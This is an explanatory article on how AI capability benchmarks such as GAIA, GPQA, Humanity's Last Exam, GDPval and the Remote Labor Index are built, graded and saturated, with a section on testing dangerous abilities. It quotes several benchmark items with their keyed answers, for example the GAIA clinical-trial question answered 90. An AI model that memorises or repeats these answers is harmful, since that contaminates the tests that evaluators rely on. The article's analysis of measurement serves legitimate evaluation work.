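# Benchmarks for economically important AI abilities: how they are built, why they saturate, and how dangerous abilities are tested

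## What a capability test is made of

A capability test is an organised attempt to find out what an AI system can do. Researchers call any such test an *evaluation*, whether it uses written questions, trials with human participants or open-ended probing by experts. The most common kind is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets people in different places test different systems and compare the results. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write software. They can also search the web or operate a computer if given the tools. Developers quote benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and the scores influence what companies buy and how governments write rules.

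An ability is economically important if people earn a living from it, as programmers and analysts do, or if its misuse would be costly. Many abilities fit both descriptions. Finding a flaw in a bank's software, for example, helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it. Benchmarks rarely reproduce paid work in full. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The rest used exam-style questions, invented exercises or partial imitations of a real job.

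### One question, taken apart

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions of the sort a person might give an assistant. One is how many patients actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in patients with acne, run between January and May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90.

In testing, that question is called an *item*, and 90 is its answer in the *answer key*, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. The key is usually right, but if the person who wrote an item misread a web page, a system that gave the true answer would lose a point. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 of their questions and withheld the answers to the other 300. Such a *held-out set* guards against *contamination*, the presence of items or answers in a model's training data, which would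 let the model repeat an answer that it could not have found. The HAL leaderboard, an independent table of test results run by a Princeton University group, uses only the public questions (165 by the count in *GAIA Benchmark*), so a high score there is somewhat harder to interpret.

The *grader* decides whether a reply is correct. It may be a person, another AI model or, in GAIA's case, a short program that compares the reply with the answer key and tolerates small differences in format. Every GAIA question comes with an instruction to end with a final answer, given in as few words as possible or as a number without units. A model that found the right page but wrote "roughly ninety patients" would break that instruction and might well lose the point. The program checks only the final answer, so a model that remembered or guessed 90 would get the same score as one that did the search.

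The *harness*, which many engineers call the *scaffold*, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets any limits on time or money. A model without a web browser cannot open the record of the acne trial, so it will fail unless it has memorised the figure, however capable it is otherwise. When Mialon and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, it answered 9.1% of the easiest questions correctly by itself and 30.3% with plug-ins, add-on tools that the researchers chose by hand to suit each question.

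The person who wrote the enrolment question needed eight steps and eight minutes to answer it, from a first web search to the right line of the trial record. A *human baseline* is the score or time of people who attempted the same items under stated conditions. For GAIA as a whole, it is 92%. The annotators were based in the United States, and most had a university degree. The 92% covers only questions that passed a check for ambiguity, in which at least one of two new annotators had to reach the question writer's answer. That selection raises the figure. GAIA is still better documented than most benchmarks, since only about a third of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any human comparison.

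The last part is the *ceiling*, the highest score that a benchmark allows in practice. It is often below 100% because some items are faulty. Mialon and colleagues expected their questions to decay as web pages changed or vanished. If the NIH corrected the trial's record to 91, a careful system would report 91 and the grader would mark it wrong. If ten of the 165 public questions went bad in this way, a perfect system would score 94%.

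### Trying hard enough, and measuring the right thing

A score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance by, for instance, improving the prompts, allowing more computation or training the model further. The Princeton group ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard version of CORE-Bench, a benchmark that requires a system to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and reproduce the results. The group's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* records 33% in one harness and 42% in another. The same model scored 78% in *Claude Code*, a harness that Anthropic built for programming.

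The figure reached 95% after the grading was also corrected, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Among other faults, the grader had rejected an answer of 96.12 because the answer key gave 96.124991. The Princeton group then declared the benchmark solved in a note on its page *CORE-Bench Hard*. The original 42% had greatly understated what the model could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes more generally that a claim about what a model can do describes only the set-up of one test unless it explains how the capability was elicited.

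Even perfect elicitation does not help if the items measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is named for. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is a quantity, such as intelligence, that can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts this with a person's height, which can be. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose questions many testers reuse. Contestants may not use calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle large and awkward numbers, although a reader might assume so from the words "mathematics benchmark". Only 53% of the benchmarks in the review came with any evidence for their construct validity.

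GAIA has a similar problem, which the paper acknowledges. A real user would probably ask a vaguer question than the one about the acne trial, and a good assistant would cope with the vagueness. The question includes dates and a named website so that only one answer can be right. These details make it easy to grade, but also less like the work it stands for.

### Three uses of a result

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, begins *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by advising testers to decide why they are testing, since the purpose shapes every later choice. Most tests are meant to compare models, track progress over time, or decide whether a model is safe to release. A test that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

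Comparing two models fairly requires giving both the same items and the same grader. Whether they should also share a harness is less obvious because, as the Network's guidance points out, a prompt that suits a model badly gives little idea of what the model could do. But mixing harnesses carelessly is worse. On the hard version of CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% in Claude Code, and the newer Opus 4.5 scored the same in a different harness. A table of those two results would make the models look equal, although Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher when both used Claude Code. Comparison also needs items of suitable difficulty, since items that every model passes or every model fails cannot separate them, and it needs plenty of them. On a test of 165 questions, a two-point lead is about three answers. A comparison can still be valid with a few faulty items, provided they lower every model's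 score by the same amount.

A benchmark for tracking progress must stay the same for years and leave room for scores to rise. The second condition has become hard to meet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI. Scores can also mislead well before they reach the maximum, because when only the hardest items remain, a large gain in ability may raise the score only slightly. Anthropic describes how Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests allowed a single attempt at short problems, while the model had improved on longer and more complex ones. A human baseline is particularly useful for tracking progress because it gives a fixed point to compare scores with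 over time.

Rankings hardly matter to a release decision, because all the models being compared may be harmless, or all may be dangerous. The developer needs to know whether the model can do a particular harmful thing well enough to require protection, which is why several companies set capability thresholds in advance. Underestimating the model is the worse mistake here, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) holds that elicitation should match what a motivated bad actor could achieve, and that testers should use a version of the model whose safeguards do not suppress its abilities. It acknowledges that elicitation can always be improved further, and leaves open how much effort is enough.

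How testers count attempts should also depend on the test's purpose. If a model succeeds at a task three times out of four, and its attempts are independent, it will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time, but at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. The first figure matters to a shop that wants the model to process refunds, while the second matters to anyone worried about computer intruders, who can try again after a failure.

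### Why four abilities get tests of their own

Four abilities get particular attention in decisions about whether to release a model: AI research, attacks on computer systems, help with biological weapons, and persuasion. AI research is perhaps the least obvious of these, since it is legal work. The worry is that a system that can do it could speed up the development of its successors, leaving less time to test everything else. The harm from the other three is more direct and falls largely on people who never chose to use the system. An attacker can run many copies of a model against many targets at once. A single successful biological attack could kill a great number of people, so even modest help to a small group matters. Salespeople and campaigners use persuasion every day, but fraudsters also rely on it, and a model can hold a separate conversation with each of a million people.

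Ordinary test items with an answer key are a poor way to measure these abilities. Testers can't let a model help release a pathogen and then grade the outcome, so they must use substitutes. Arguing that a substitute is relevant to the real harm requires a *threat model*, a description of who might cause the harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. The result often depends as much on the person using the model as on the model itself. In those cases testers need to measure *uplift*, how much better people do with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, and this takes a trial with human participants. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers automatically graded tests and leaves uplift studies for separate treatment. NIST, the American standards institute, also acknowledges in its guidance that automated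 benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

### Saturation and stagnation

The best models' scores on a benchmark tend to converge eventually. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In both, the best models cannot be told apart by their scores. In *saturation* those scores are near the ceiling, while in *stagnation* they are well below it. The paper also turns its definition of saturation into a numerical index. Neither definition refers to human performance, so a benchmark on which models outscore people can still measure differences between the models.

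Scores on the 75 hardest questions in GAIA were stagnant in 2023. Mialon and colleagues tested four systems on these questions, and all four scored zero, while the human annotators scored 87%. All four systems were versions of GPT-4 with different tools, so their shared failure is not very surprising. A new kind of model or a better harness can end such stagnation and make the benchmark informative again. Stagnation can also come from noise in the measurement or defects in the items. It is hard to distinguish from saturation, because testers seldom know the highest score a model could achieve. If a fifth of a benchmark's items had wrong answers in the key, models that answered all the other items correctly would score about 80%, and they would appear stagnant even though they had reached the ceiling.

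Akhtar and colleagues rightly treat saturation as neutral in itself. If the test is valid and the models have mastered the task, saturation is good news, since it means that AI systems can now do the task reliably. Anthropic recommends that developers keep running such a test after each change to a system, because a drop from nearly 100% is a sign that something has broken. Saturation is a loss when real differences between models persist but the test's items are too few or too shallow to reveal them. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model that fails an easy version of a harmful task, despite serious elicitation, probably cannot manage the hard version either, which is useful to know before release. Once models pass every item, testers can no longer draw that reassurance from the test, although they have not yet shown that anyone could use the model to cause the harm.

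## Writing questions with one right answer

A program can grade a question reliably only if the question has one right answer, and someone other than the writer should be able to confirm that answer. A useful benchmark also needs questions that current models get wrong. These requirements conflict because a model is also marked wrong when the answer key is mistaken, so choosing questions that models miss can also select questions with faulty keys. GAIA, GPQA (a set of science questions for specialists) and Humanity's Last Exam each address this conflict differently.

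### Easy for people, tedious to carry out

Benchmark builders usually made tests harder for models by making them harder for people, but by 2023 this had begun to fail. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of roughly 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, while people without specialist training scored 34.5%. Mialon and colleagues therefore wanted questions for their benchmark, GAIA, that almost anyone could answer with a browser and some patience, but only by completing a series of steps without a mistake. They compare these questions to proof of work, a computer security technique that uses puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check.

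The researchers wrote some questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Each question had to draw on one or more reliable sources, such as Wikipedia articles. The answer had to be a number or a few words, could not change over time, and could not already be on the internet in plain text. As a check, the researchers typed the questions into a search engine and read the first page of results. They could work out the answer to 7.4% of the easiest questions this way, and to none of the others.

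GAIA has three levels of difficulty, based on how many steps and tools the annotator used. Level 1 (146 questions) generally needs at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 (245 questions) needs roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 (75 questions) has no upper limit. The researchers applied these definitions loosely. The question about the acne trial took its writer eight steps but is in Level 1, presumably because it needs only a web browser. Still, the levels do seem to track difficulty. People took about 7 minutes on an average Level 1 question and 18 on Level 3, and GPT-4 with plugins scored 30% on Level 1 and zero on Level 3.

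One Level 3 question in GAIA begins with a photograph of two astronauts that NASA published on 21 January 2006. The system must identify the astronaut who looks smaller, find the group of recruits he belonged to, name the member who had spent the least time in space, and give that time in minutes. The question sets a cut-off date of August 2023 and excludes anyone who never flew in space, so that only one answer is correct. The answer must be a surname, a semicolon and a number with commas marking the thousands. The answer key gives "White; 5876", without the comma. A grader that compared answers character by character would fail a model that had followed the instructions exactly, but GAIA's grader allows for some differences in format.

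Ambiguity is hard to spot, especially for the person who wrote the question. Mialon and colleagues gave each of 623 new questions to two more annotators, who answered independently. Only 68% of the questions were valid as written. The share was 75% at Level 1 and 47% at Level 3, probably because Level 3 questions take more steps and each step gives annotators another chance to disagree. The researchers fixed the remaining questions where they could and dropped the others. They estimate that each question took two hours of annotators' time, including the checks.

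The same check produced the human baseline of 92%, which counts only attempts at valid questions. A question was valid if both annotators matched the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had simply made a mistake. Questions that both annotators got wrong were excluded, so the baseline could not have fallen below 50%.

The published percentages give a rough idea of how much this selection matters. If no answer to a rejected question matched the writer's, the annotators matched the writer on about 63% of all 623 candidates. If one of the two annotators matched on every rejected question, the figure is 79%. It can't be higher, because a question on which both matched would have been valid. Many of the mismatches were the fault of the question, so these figures don't show that people would score around 70% on GAIA. But some rejected questions may simply have been hard, and the 92% leaves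 those out. The selection makes little difference to the comparison Mialon and colleagues wanted to draw in 2023, when GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. It matters much more once a system scores 85% or 90%, because the human figure is too imprecise to show whether the system is above or below it.

### Questions for specialists

Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 to test the specialist knowledge that GAIA deliberately avoids. The name is short for "Google-Proof Q&A", because an outsider should not be able to find the answers by searching the web. They report that the benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. A specialist wrote each question and explained the answer. Other specialists in the field then tried to answer it, and the writer revised it based on their comments. Finally, skilled people from other fields tried it with access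 to the web.

These non-experts scored 34%. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about 12% of the answers. The specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes found afterwards. The gap between the two groups is good evidence that the questions require expertise. But the specialists disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions in their own field, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the specialist or the key was wrong.

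Rein and colleagues dealt with this by selecting a subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond. A question qualified if both specialists who checked it chose the keyed answer and most of the non-experts did not. Requiring both specialists to choose the keyed answer is a sensible check on the key, because two people guessing blindly would both do so only one time in sixteen. However, the specialists may share a misconception with the question's writer.

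The same rule cannot provide a human baseline. The specialists who checked the questions score 100% on Diamond because it includes only questions they both answered correctly, and a new specialist would probably score less. If every specialist had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, about 42% of the questions would pass this test by luck, and a third specialist would still score 65% on them. If all specialists instead knew the same 65% of the answers and missed the rest, the third would score 100% on the selected questions. The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but the selection doesn't show where. Non-experts' scores on Diamond are biased downward, since the rule kept questions on which they did badly. To compare a model with specialists on Diamond, a tester would need to recruit specialists who had no part in choosing the questions.

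Later checks suggest that the Diamond answer key is fairly accurate. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with deliberate errors, expert validators rechecked all 198 Diamond questions. They disagreed with the question writers on seven (3.5%), which the researchers marked as unreliable. For several of these, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt about the answer. A validator can evidently choose the expected option on a multiple-choice question despite having doubts that a written answer would have revealed.

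*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) checked GPQA without experts. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. The audit used it to find items where the pattern of many models' answers favours an option other than the keyed one, and flagged six of the 165 Diamond items it covered. On these items, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on a single option that the key marks as wrong. The paper explains this option as a good trap, of the kind that GPQA's writers set for non-experts. This may well be right, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern, and the paper assumes that the keys are correct because non-experts cannot reliably judge them. The six items are therefore candidates for expert review and should not be added to the seven known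 errors.

### Keeping only what the models fail

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be hard for the best models (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest ask for a short exact answer. A prize fund of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got in could also become a co-author of the paper.

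Before people reviewed a question, a panel of models that included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by adding options. The system logged over 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers with graduate degrees, who helped the writers improve them. A second round of review determined the final set.

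This filter raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. If five of 100 candidate questions have this fault and models can solve 80% of the other 95, the filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19. It keeps all five faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer does not match the key. Five of the remaining 24 questions are therefore faulty, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

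In general, if *e* is the share of candidates with wrong keys and *s* is the share of sound candidates that models solve, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)). This share rises as models improve. With the same 5% of wrong keys, it is about 10% if models solve half of the sound questions, and 51% if they solve 95% of them. The formula overstates the problem a little, since a model can make the same mistake as the writer or pick the wrongly keyed option by chance. The writer sees the same message, that the models have failed and the question may go forward, whether the question is too hard for the models or contains an error.

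The quality of the questions then depends on the human review. Because many questions were so specialised, the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. That is very little time for a question at the edge of a research field. Reviewers could judge whether a question was clear and suitable, but they would often have had to take the answer on trust.

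Filtering against models also affects how the first scores should be read. The low scores on Humanity's Last Exam were partly by design, as the paper acknowledges. When Phan and colleagues ran the finished exam, the models used for filtering still scored above zero, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1. A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten will usually fail a single attempt, so the question gets in, and the model sometimes answers it correctly on a later run. Luck can affect the selection of questions in GPQA Diamond too, because specialists may have guessed the right answers to some of the questions it kept. The Humanity's Last Exam paper rightly warns that small changes near zero mean little. The filter was also harder on the models it used than on others, which may account for some of the lead of o3-mini, which was not used for filtering and scored 13.4% on the text-only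 questions.

### The dispute over chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used one of FutureHouse's own agents together with independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a slightly lower figure and reports that reviewers spent a few minutes on each question.

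One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial gases leave it out. The models got the question wrong, but reaching the official answer depends more on spotting the trick than on knowing chemistry. FutureHouse thought the rule that models had to fail each question had encouraged trick questions.

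Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper with their own review of a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Several experts checked each question, and its author had a chance to respond. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to reject an answer, a rule Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's approach. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer by citing a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Phan and colleagues add that some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which a literature search will not find, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

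The first part of this reply is convincing. An outside expert can be wrong about a question at the edge of a field, and an AI agent that searches the literature certainly can be, so a single objection should not settle the matter. The rest is weaker because, according to the paper's abstract, each question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An answer that rests on an unpublished experiment may be true but is hard to verify, and "the most plausible option" is a different standard from the right answer. Phan and colleagues also point out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions, which is a good reason to leave such questions out of an exam with a fixed answer key.

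The estimated disagreement rate for the whole public set is 15.4%, after two rounds of checks on 200 questions each. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 20%. A disagreement doesn't always mean the listed answer is wrong, but if the experts were right each time, a perfect model would score about 85%.

The final error rate of 15.4% does not mean that the contributors were careless. If the 70,000 logged attempts were all different questions, fewer than one in five got past the models, and the filter would have multiplied any error rate by more than five. An error rate of only about 3% among the submissions, which would be respectable for almost any exam, would then be enough to produce the final rate, provided that reviewers rejected sound and faulty questions equally often. The required rate is higher if many attempts were repeated tries at the same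 question, as seems likely. The audit results are about what one would expect from this arithmetic, but they do not prove that the filter caused the errors, because nobody has published the error rate of the rejected questions.

After release, the organisers looked for errors by paying members of the public to report serious ones and recruiting students to solve a sample of questions in full. The public programme ended on 21 March 2025, according to Scale AI. The organisers also removed questions that a model could answer easily with a web search. An earlier abstract on the Scale Labs site lists 3,000 questions, 500 more than the current paper, and these removals presumably explain at least part of the difference.

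### What the builder has to choose

Benchmark builders can write questions that are hard for everyone or hard only for models. GAIA-style questions, which are the second kind, are much easier to check, since two people with no special training can confirm an answer in minutes and their scores provide a rough human baseline. But a model may fail them only because its harness lacks a tool. Expert questions cover knowledge that people are paid for, but each one needs a checker about as qualified as its writer. A human baseline may also be impractical. The main results for Humanity's Last Exam cover only models, and no single person could be expected to do well in both category theory and Biblical Hebrew.

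Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they reward guessing and let a model reach the right option by bad reasoning. Free-form answers avoid this but need a more complicated grader. GAIA can use a short program because its questions specify the answer's format, whereas Humanity's Last Exam uses another model, o3-mini, to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists grading faults as a cause of invalid questions, alongside ambiguous wording and wrong keys. With a grading fault, the question and key may be sound, but the program rejects a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

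Finally, test makers must choose between a few thoroughly checked questions and many less thoroughly checked ones. A large set reduces the effect of chance. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and less than one point on the 15,000 of MMLU. But adding questions doesn't reduce the share with wrong answer keys if the new questions are as faulty as the old. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how models explain their reasoning, cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, which would mean around 1,000 faulty questions, and describes the errors as concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics.

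Wrong answer keys lower the best models' scores the most, which makes those models look closer to the others than they are. On a four-option question with a wrong key, a model that guesses blindly gets the point a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the true answer never gets it. *Lie to Me* is therefore not quite right to argue that, because every model faces the same questions, such errors do not affect comparisons between models.

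Checking every question takes a lot of time and money. At GAIA's two hours per question, 466 questions take about 930 hours, and 15,000 would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. Specialists also cost more than GAIA's annotators did. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reduces the work by using the statistical pattern of models' right and wrong answers to pick out fifty suspicious questions from a benchmark. Experts then check only those. For the medical benchmarks in the study, two licensed medical professionals did the checking.

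## Building tests from paid work

A test made from paid work can rarely use an answer key, because work such as a price quotation or a floor plan has no single right answer. Instead, the test's builders choose a set of occupations, ask people in them to supply assignments and the finished work, and then ask others in the same trade to judge a model's output. The score reflects economic value better than an exam score does, but it depends heavily on which jobs the builders picked and how strict the judges were.

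### From occupations to assignments

To build its benchmark GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). In each sector, it chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o labelled each task listed for an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. People in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, but that includes pay for work that GDPval leaves out, such as physical work and meetings.

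Practitioners with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote the assignments for GDPval after passing an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished deliverable. Each task went through at least three human reviews. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must turn a price list into a quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. The tasks take an experienced person about seven hours on average.

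### Comparing a model's work with a person's

For the 220 public tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, so scoring one model took nearly 2,000 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work. The blinding was imperfect, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models by their style.

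The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Among the seven models in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6%. By April 2026 the top score was 84.9%, for GPT-5.5, followed by 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*. A model exactly as good as a person would score slightly above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. In February 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. With that share of ties, a model as good as a person would score 57%.

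Expert graders now prefer the best models' work to that of other experts more often than not. But the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and appearance influenced their judgments. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts before submitting, it stopped producing the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five points. A client would welcome the tidier document, but the analysis in it may not have improved. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own model tests, scores analysis and presentation separately in its office-work benchmark, AA-Briefcase. On that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on analysis and worse on presentation.

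The GPT-5 deliverables that lost were often still usable. When other experts re-examined them, they preferred the model's version in about 23% of cases and rated roughly half of the deliverables usable but weaker than the person's. About 29% were bad, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or advised fraud.

The effect on an expert's working time depends on how long the checking takes. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job alone if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

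*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the expert would take alone. For GPT-5, *H* averaged 404 minutes, *R* 109 minutes and *M* between four and five, with a win rate of 39%. The total is about 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times faster than the expert makes the expert only 1.12 times faster. With the same times and a win rate of 85%, the expert would be about 2.3 times faster. Even a model that never lost would give a speed-up of only 3.6, unless people learned to check its work more quickly or stopped checking it.

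The formula underrates the model by counting the full *H* for every rejected draft, although fixing a draft may be quicker than starting again. It also ignores the time supervisors already spend reviewing people's work. But it favors the model by leaving out the consequences of a serious mistake, an omission the paper acknowledges.

### Accepting a whole freelance project

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is built from work that people had already completed. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. These samples supplied most of the 240 projects in the final set. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and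 the median price was $200. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of its features, took the freelancer 60 hours. The researchers keep 230 projects private to prevent contamination.

Three people compare the model's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. The researchers had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the model's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

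In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, produced acceptable work on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the $143,991 total. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues take the judges' 94.4% agreement rate as a sign of high reliability, but it is weak evidence when nearly every deliverable fails. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. The judges spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project. That is long enough to notice a corrupted file or a missing video, so the low scores are probably about right. As models improve, their faults will become subtler and take longer to find.

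By mid-2026 the highest published rate was 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise came from a better harness. The original agents had one hour per project, according to Brand and Burnham, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more professional software, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The models themselves have probably improved a good deal too. Claude Opus 4.5 had already received more time and software but scored only about 4%, and the three newer models got very different results in similar conditions, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50.

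This test still needs human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where it passed about 3% of projects, as people did. It was too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and make realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, a kind of work that AI models still do badly.

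### Why the two scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Practitioners wrote them from experience | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 1.7% |
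| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Task length can't account for much of the gap. Models do win less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that they fail on short projects about as often as on long ones. Scores are also low on the benchmark APEX-Agents, even though its assignments from banking, consulting and law take only about two hours. The best model had reached 30% by February 2026. That comparison is rougher, because the builders had revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

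GDPval and APEX-Agents both supply all the information the work requires, so the amount of context explains little of the difference between them, but it does matter within each test. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 had to work out for itself where to find the data and how to approach the problem, and its win rate fell. APEX-Agents makes the work harder by hiding the relevant files among documents from unrelated projects.

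GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar standards of acceptance, since both count work that matches the professional's as a success. GDPval is harsher on a deliverable that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's, because that deliverable loses the comparison. The Remote Labor Index is stricter about completeness, since a client may reject a whole project over one broken part. If a project had ten parts and a model got each one right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 20% of the time. That could explain much of the gap in scores, but then longer projects should fail more often, unless the number of parts has little to do with how many hours a project takes.

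The type of output is probably the largest factor. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as work that is common to many professions and that models already do at close to human level. Their own benchmark consists mainly of work that a person has to see or hear to judge, which current models are worse at making and checking. The agents also work on Linux, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they have to use less capable substitutes. The agents' successes in 2025 were often in audio, images, written reports or code for interactive charts. Neither score is a good estimate for paid work in general, and the GDPval result is very weak evidence of how well models produce architectural drawings.

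### Full and partial credit in computer use

Much office work consists of using software, and some benchmarks test this by giving a model a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The tasks in the original OSWorld took people about two minutes, and the best models now complete over 80% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab, replaced them with 108 workflows that take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim on an old web portal by matching receipts to bank records and finding the employee's details in a previous report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent has to do.

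The tasks are realistic, but practitioners supplied few of them. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% after watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely.

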